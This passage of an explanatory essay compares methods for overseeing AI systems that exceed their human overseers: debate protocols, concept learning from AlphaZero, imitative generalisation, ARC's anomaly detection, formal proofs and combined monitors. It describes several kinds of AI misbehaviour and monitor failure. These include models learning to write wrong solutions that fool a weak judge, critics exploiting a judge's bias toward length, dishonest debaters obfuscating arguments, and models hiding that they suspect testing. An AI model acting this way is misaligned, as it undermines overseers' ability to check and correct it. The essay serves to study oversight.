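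The results are encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But with those counts, an average gain of 0.85 implies an ordinary standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported error suggests.

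The study also had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles at random. They acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, which would raise their scores without teaching them any particular concept. A comparison group that studied surprising moves from unrelated concepts would have helped to show whether the players had learned the concepts or only this general habit.

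The study didn't test whether the players could explain the concepts or still use them months later. Schut and colleagues themselves found the concepts hard to put into words and warned that their descriptions might be incomplete. A player may therefore have learned to recognise a pattern they couldn't describe. That would be enough to win a game, but it would make it harder for an overseer to justify a decision.

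### Using an AI as a microscope

The AlphaZero study resembles an older proposal by Chris Olah, who was leading an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of his thinking, describes how people could train a model to predict data, study what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions, without the model ever acting in the world. Olah called this a microscope AI, because people would use it to see patterns in the data that they couldn't see unaided. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give people access to the knowledge of language that it uses to translate.

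Suppose the shop's reviewers had used the model this way, studying what it had learned from ten years of merge decisions. They might have found that they usually approved tidy changes from trusted authors without much scrutiny. That pattern makes the model unsafe as a judge, but knowing about it would have helped them improve their reviews.

Olah agreed that microscopes would probably not be competitive with systems that act. A person has to understand each insight before anyone can use it, while an agent can act on what it has learned immediately. He thought the approach might still be possible if interpretability tools became much better, or if the field turned away from building agents. Even if the field didn't, one group of developers with very good tools and a strong lead over its rivals might be able to rely on microscopes for quite some time.

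He also expected models' concepts to become clearer as models approached human ability, then increasingly "alien" as models surpassed it. A microscope would therefore become harder to use when people could learn the most from it. On this account, an overseer with AI assistance might understand the models for longer, but she would then also depend on the assistant's explanations.

### Making sense of a machine's result

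Mathematicians recently had to work out why a machine's result was true. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that use only addition and multiplication to turn several numbers into the same number of new ones. The conjecture was that if such a function stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another function of the same kind can reverse it. In July 2026, a mathematician announced a three-dimensional counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) contains a machine-checked proof of the counterexample, dated the same day as the announcement.

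The example takes only a short calculation to check. Three different inputs give the same output, so the function has no inverse. But the calculation doesn't show why such a function exists. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote that in this form the example looks like "a massive miracle", since more than a thousand terms have to cancel.

His explanation, which builds on other mathematicians' work, starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Three different pairs give the product (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because any of the three factors can be the linear one. But if the polynomials change only slightly, the roots stay far enough apart to tell which one belonged to the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible near each point but not overall.

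The remaining task is to reduce this construction to three dimensions without losing either property. Tao showed by calculation that this works for one type of three-dimensional slice, but said he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

He published this the day after the announcement, so an expert can sometimes understand a machine's result quickly. It helped that the explanation relied on established mathematics, and he also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and check some calculations. But he explained why the counterexample works, not how Fable found it, and an overseer looking for misbehaviour would need to know how Fable found it.

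Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that answers alone are not enough even in mathematics, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Similarly, an overseer who has never heard of sessions that stay open on a server won't ask the shop's model about them, even if it would answer honestly.

### When the teacher may be wrong

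Learning concepts takes a lot of expert time. The AlphaZero study covered 13 concepts with four of the world's best chess players, while dictionaries of features for large models have millions of entries. If an expert needed one hour per concept, a million concepts would take about 500 working years. Overseers would have to choose which concepts to learn, and might have to start again when a new model replaced the old one.

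Chess also makes it easy to tell whether a lesson is worth learning, because better ideas win more games. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) describes games as a rare example of machines' strategies influencing how people solve problems, and argues that people must be able to recognise easily that a machine's strategy is better. Oversight seldom gives such a clear signal. People might notice the fault in the login change only after a customer's account had been misused, if at all.

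Without that signal, learning from a model can make an overseer worse at her job. The grandmasters' scores measured how often they agreed with AlphaZero, which is reasonable when AlphaZero is a much better player. Suppose the shop trained its reviewers the same way, by showing them the model's verdicts until they could predict new ones. Their scores would rise as they learned the wave-through pattern, which is a real concept in the model, but they would also become more likely to repeat the model's mistake of approving the login change.

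The shop could reduce this risk by asking reviewers both what the model will decide and whether the change is safe. It could score the second answer against evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as a test that logs out and checks the server. It could also withhold the lessons from some reviewers and investigate whenever the two groups disagreed. A disagreement would still show that the lessons had changed people's judgement when nobody can check the work independently, but not whether they had improved it.

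Who chooses the lessons also matters. Schut and colleagues selected AlphaZero's examples by fixed rules, and AlphaZero's training didn't reward it for influencing the people who studied them. A language model that defines its own concepts has more control over what its overseers learn. If its training rewarded it for their approval, it may tend to produce definitions that make its behaviour look reasonable.

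## Which approach works for systems that exceed their overseers?

A system can exceed its overseer in different ways. It may only work faster, so she could follow every step if she had time. Its work may be so large or technical that she can check any small part but never the whole. Or its decision may depend on a fact that she can't state in any concept she has. An explanation that helps in one case may be useless in another.

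With the forty-line login change, the reviewer lacks only time. If she traced what happens when a customer logs out, she would find the open session within an afternoon. Readable reasoning is very useful because she can use it to find where to look, then check it against the code. She needs faithful reasoning, or the model's native concepts, only if she also wants to know why the model missed the fault. If she hands the reading to an AI monitor, she saves time, but her review then has the monitor's weaknesses. The physics monitors, for example, often dropped a correct criticism when someone told them the answer was right.

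### Letting an opponent find the flaw

Suppose the shop's model rewrites the whole program and justifies the rewrite with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. If the overseer checks 20 steps at random, she has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. She would have to check 500 to have a 50% chance. But if an opponent knows where the flaw is and points to it, she only has to check that step.

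In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a training method based on this idea. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and the system that convinces the judge earns the reward. Researchers usually combine debate with decomposition, in which the system defending the answer splits its claim into smaller ones and the opponent picks one to dispute. If each round halves the argument, ten rounds reduce 1,000 steps to one.

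In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe how debate could work for code. The opponent says that a function returns the wrong value. The defender traces the function line by line, and the opponent disputes a line that calls a library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the program uses a different version. The judge can check which version it uses without understanding the rest of the program.

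*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a variant of debate called cross-examination, in which the defender gives a probability for each next step of a computation. The opponent either accepts the probability or stops the debate, in which case the judge rules on that probability alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the debate she has to inspect, and concludes that even complex questions can require very few.

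A debate tests whether an answer is right, not why the model gave it. The debaters can think in any concepts, provided they can argue in terms the judge understands, so debate suits models with unfamiliar concepts. But if the shop's model approved a safe change only because it recognised the author, its answer should still win the debate, and the overseer would not learn that the model approves changes for that reason.

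### When neither side can find the flaw

Debate fails if the opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. A dishonest debater can cause this by splitting an easy question into very hard ones. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose in early debate experiments without anyone planning it. The judge can't just take the opponent's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because the opponent could say the same about a correct argument.

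An earlier protocol avoided the problem by requiring the defender to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For the rewritten program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, which would eliminate most of the saving.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover, Alice, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but her opponent, the estimator Bob, now gives each a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick one and say whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

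Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob can give every step a 99.9% chance of being right. Alice can't show that any of these figures is unreasonable, so she loses, as she should. But Bob can give the same figures if all 1,000 steps are right and the conclusion needs every one of them. He is then wrong by only 0.1 percentage points on each step, which may be too little for Alice to exploit, so a correct argument can also lose.

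Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that a correct claim has at least one stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. An honest Alice can then always win. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice even without stability, though he needs computing power comparable to hers. In 2026 they corrected the definition of stability in their main theorem. The protocol is conservative because it rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments.

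*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method and strengthens its guarantee. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice lists two thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she has wrongly listed at least a sixth of them. When Bob picks a paper at random from her list, he has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking a wrongly listed one.

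If Alice says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new protocol, he can win by showing that her argument is this sensitive to error. The shop's 1,000-step argument would fail for the same reason, and the model would have to offer something less sensitive, such as several overlapping sets of tests.

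Debate saves the most judgements when claims rest on further claims. If each claim rests on 99 papers, three levels deep, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements. If Bob has a one in four chance of success at each level, a single run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 190 runs would catch it 95% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every individual question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better without assumptions about how people judge.

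### What happens in real debates

The theory assumes that the judge decides simple questions correctly, and experiments show that this depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

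The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the subject, so the debates did correct people. But guessing would be right 50% of the time, and more than two in five judgements were still wrong after the debates. Pooling several people's weighted votes did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

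Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the weaker judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to treat the criticism as testimony rather than check it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

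Training is a harder test, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

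However, the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of up to 150 words, but a short limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

All three experiments used questions with known answers. They support using debate to make an overseer's limited attention go further, at least when the critic is good and the judge checks the disputed point.

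### Searching for a rule that people can use

Debate leaves the overseer with the concepts she already has, whereas imitative generalisation would first give her some of the model's knowledge. Paul Christiano devised the idea, and Beth Barnes explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

Her example is a set of dog photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. A network trained on them may learn that white pixels in the lower half mean "husky", and then fail on huskies standing on grass. People would find it much more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf. The method therefore searches for a written rule z with the highest score:

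score(z) = log P(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the rule. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that people following the rule would give photograph xᵢ its correct label yᵢ. If both rules fit the photographs equally well but people consider the one about the dog a million times more plausible, that rule scores higher by log 1,000,000, or about 13.8. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement so that the search can cover more rules than people could read. People then apply the highest-scoring rule to new photographs, and another model learns to imitate their answers.

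In the diamond problem, a human simulator is dangerous because it repeats what uninformed people would believe. But here the people have already learned the rule, so a model that copies their answers passes on some of what a network could have found in the data.

The method works only if a readable rule exists that predicts about as well as the network. Suppose a network gets 95% of cases right and the best rule that people can follow gets 85%. The overseer must either give up ten percentage points of accuracy or accept a system that relies on patterns she doesn't understand. Barnes says it isn't clear whether text can efficiently convey some kinds of knowledge, such as how proteins fold. Even if a good enough rule exists, it might be too long to read without help from something like debate.

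Barnes also suggests replacing the text with a network whose parts are labelled. A blind person could then recognise a husky by learning that the parts for pointed ears and a fluffy coat are active, without working through pixels. But someone has to make sure the labels are true. If the part that detects snow is labelled "husky", it will fit the training photographs perfectly, and people would have to notice that it ignores ears and fur. She calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

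### Explanations that only a machine reads

If a thief steals the diamond from the vault using unknown physics, there may be no rule people can read that describes what he did. An opponent in a debate could say that the diamond is gone, but he couldn't prove it to the judge, and a liar could make the same claim. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that even optimists typically expect monitoring to break down once people can't recognise malicious behaviour that an untrusted adviser points out to them.

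The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which posed the diamond problem and which Christiano now runs, is trying to do without human understanding at this point. According to a summary of ARC's *Competing with sampling*, its explanations may be as large and incomprehensible as the model itself. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate how the model behaves, including how often it would cause a catastrophe.

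Ordinary testing can't measure very rare failures. If a model fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. But if an analysis of the network showed that it fails only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a thousand, we could multiply those probabilities to get a failure rate of one in a billion without observing any failures. This estimate would be badly wrong if the conditions had a common cause, so the explanation has to include any such connection.

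ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. If 60 of the first 100 numbers checked do, sampling would suggest a share of 60%. A mechanistic estimate starts at a presumed 50% and treats the unchecked numbers as unrelated to the checked ones, so it rises only to about 50.000001%. The same caution would apply to a model that behaves well in every test, since it may have learned to behave well only in tests.

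ARC's full plan is to watch a network during training, record each new structure as it forms, and use the record to improve the estimate. Developers would then train the network until its estimated risk was low enough. ARC wants to watch the training because a finished network could in principle be so scrambled that nobody could analyse it.

The same approach might flag an answer that a model produced for an unusual reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. An explanation of the vault's predictor would account for the diamond the screen normally shows. The algorithm would then check whether the same mechanism accounts for the picture predicted for a new plan. If it didn't, something else must have put the diamond on the screen, and the system would raise an alarm even if nobody knew the cause. A harmless change, such as a new lamp, might also trigger the alarm, so the method would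 need a precise definition of an unusual reason. ARC's researcher writes that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and that it is mostly set aside for now.

As of 2026, this work has made progress but is still far from such uses. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of small networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does, and it has launched a public contest to improve on it. It has also made progress with trained two-layer networks. In an earlier study of small language models, according to a summary of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, the estimates beat simple sampling but did no better than searching for inputs that cause rare behaviour.

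Christiano describes the programme as a bet on two claims. He thinks the first, that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding these explanations is not much harder than training the networks. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. A critic in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objects that an explanation of a model's good performance might leave out its hidden plans, because those plans contribute nothing to the performance. Someone at ARC replies that ARC now has clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily comforting ones.

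### Proofs that nobody needs to follow

In mathematics, a machine can already check explanations for people. The program Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a proof can establish a theorem even if it is a million lines long and full of ideas that no mathematician has had. The names in the proof don't matter either. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (2026) disguised the names in a set of arithmetic problems, and Lean's compiler could still check the models' proofs directly.

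Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement, so people still have to read the statement to check that it is the right one. The shop could ask for a proof that "after a customer logs out, the server keeps no session record for her". If someone carelessly defined logging out as clearing the customer's browser cookie and wrote the statement about that cookie, Lean would accept a proof for the faulty login change. A proof also covers only the property in its statement, so the overseer can't learn the model's motives from it.

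ARC's explanations would give estimates rather than the certainty of a proof, but like a proof, they need a well-defined claim. Somebody has to define a catastrophe precisely enough for an algorithm to estimate its probability. ARC's researcher thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is deciding what to align a model to. People therefore still need human concepts to say what they want to avoid, even when nobody reads the explanation.

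### Whether two imperfect checks fail together

A developer can keep a model's reasoning readable and also read its activations. The benefit depends on whether the two checks miss the same problems:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose one check misses 20% of problems and another misses 30%. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of problems. If the second check misses half of the problems that the first misses, both miss 10%. If it misses all of them, both miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. Acting on either check's alarms also increases false alarms, so two checks that each wrongly flag 1% of sessions may together wrongly flag 2%.

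Nobody seems to have published this joint miss rate for serious misbehaviour by a leading model. Anwar and colleagues prove that an ideal monitor that reads the chain of thought can benefit from also seeing the activations only if they contain relevant information missing from the text. Reading activations therefore helps most when the text leaves such information out, as when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. Experiments on that model suggest that the failures are at least partly separate, since translations of its activations also missed suspicions it had stated openly.

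Taylor's personal view is that different tools currently catch different problems. Reading a model's reasoning, or just asking the model, usually exposes deliberate misbehaviour. Auditors usually find hidden goals planted by researchers by looking inside the model or writing the start of its answer for it.

Shared failures may become more common as models improve. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down reveals less of it in its text, and the unwritten reasoning may also be harder to find in its activations. If the same AI system reads both the chain of thought and the translations, one blind spot affects both checks. An overseer who lacks the relevant concept may also misunderstand both. The 6% figure is therefore least reliable for the systems that most exceed their overseers.

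Disagreement between monitors doesn't show that they are independent. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) points to evidence that weak monitors often disagree with the others because they are wrong more often. A better test is to run two monitors separately and then together on the same cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses this test on AI agents, comparing a monitor that reads the visible record, one that reads activations, and one that uses both. Developers could do the same for chains of thought and count the problems that neither monitor catches.

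The methods also have different weaknesses on the four criteria, which is another reason to combine them.

| Method | Cost in performance | Faithfulness | Coverage | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Small with a complete list, large without one | Leakage can change what a score means | Only the listed concepts | Blocks shortcuts only if nothing leaks |
| Readable chain of thought | Small to moderate, perhaps rising | Often partial | Good for long reasoning, poor for quick judgements | Weakens if training rewards clean text, and as models need less text |
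| Linear probe | Almost none | Shows that information is present, not that the model uses it | One chosen concept | May fail on unfamiliar inputs |
| Sparse autoencoder | None for the model, some extra computation | Labels can mislead | Wide, with unpredictable gaps | Labels may fail on unfamiliar inputs |
| Natural language autoencoder | None for the model, much extra computation | Themes often right, details often invented | Wide, but limited to what it puts into words | Nobody can yet check the motives it reports |
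| Debate | Extra models and slower training | Tests the answer, not its cause | Flaws that an opponent can find and a judge can check | Critics can exploit a weak judge |
| Imitative generalisation | Unknown | People apply the rule themselves | Whatever a readable rule can hold | Untested |
| People learning a model's concepts | Many hours of experts' time | Hard to confirm | A few concepts at a time | Can pass on the model's mistakes |
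| ARC's formal explanations | Unknown | High, if the method works | Failures that people can define | High in theory, unproven in practice |
| Machine-checked proof | Work to state and prove the property | Tests the answer, not its cause | Only the stated property | Very high for that property |

### Protecting readable reasoning or preparing to lose it

Korbak and colleagues argue for protecting readable reasoning, though they say that monitoring a chain of thought, like every other known method of oversight, misses some misbehaviour. They recommend investing in it alongside the other methods. The Frontier Model Forum's brief also calls the ability to read a model's reasoning fragile, and it allows exceptions to protecting it, such as training the reasoning directly if research shows that the safety gain outweighs the loss of monitorability.

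The main reason not to rely on readable reasoning for long is that OpenAI's November 2026 study predicts it will decline. OpenAI treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that its systems are safe, but adds that monitors can also use actions or activations. If the text becomes less informative, the safety cases will have to rely more on those other sources. People can want to protect readable reasoning while expecting it to get worse, and Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, is also an author of the OpenAI study.

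They differ more on how soon it will stop being useful and whether anything will be ready to replace it. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and found them divided over whether models that reason in their activations will become dominant. The experts also disagreed about whether monitoring actions, with safeguards such as blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises the study, concludes that current oversight will probably erode and that newer methods aren't mature enough to compensate. It advises developers to preserve their existing sources of oversight and invest in fallbacks now.

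Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects good work on them would gain months or years, not decades, and he doesn't think people should count on finding a replacement in that time if they haven't already started.
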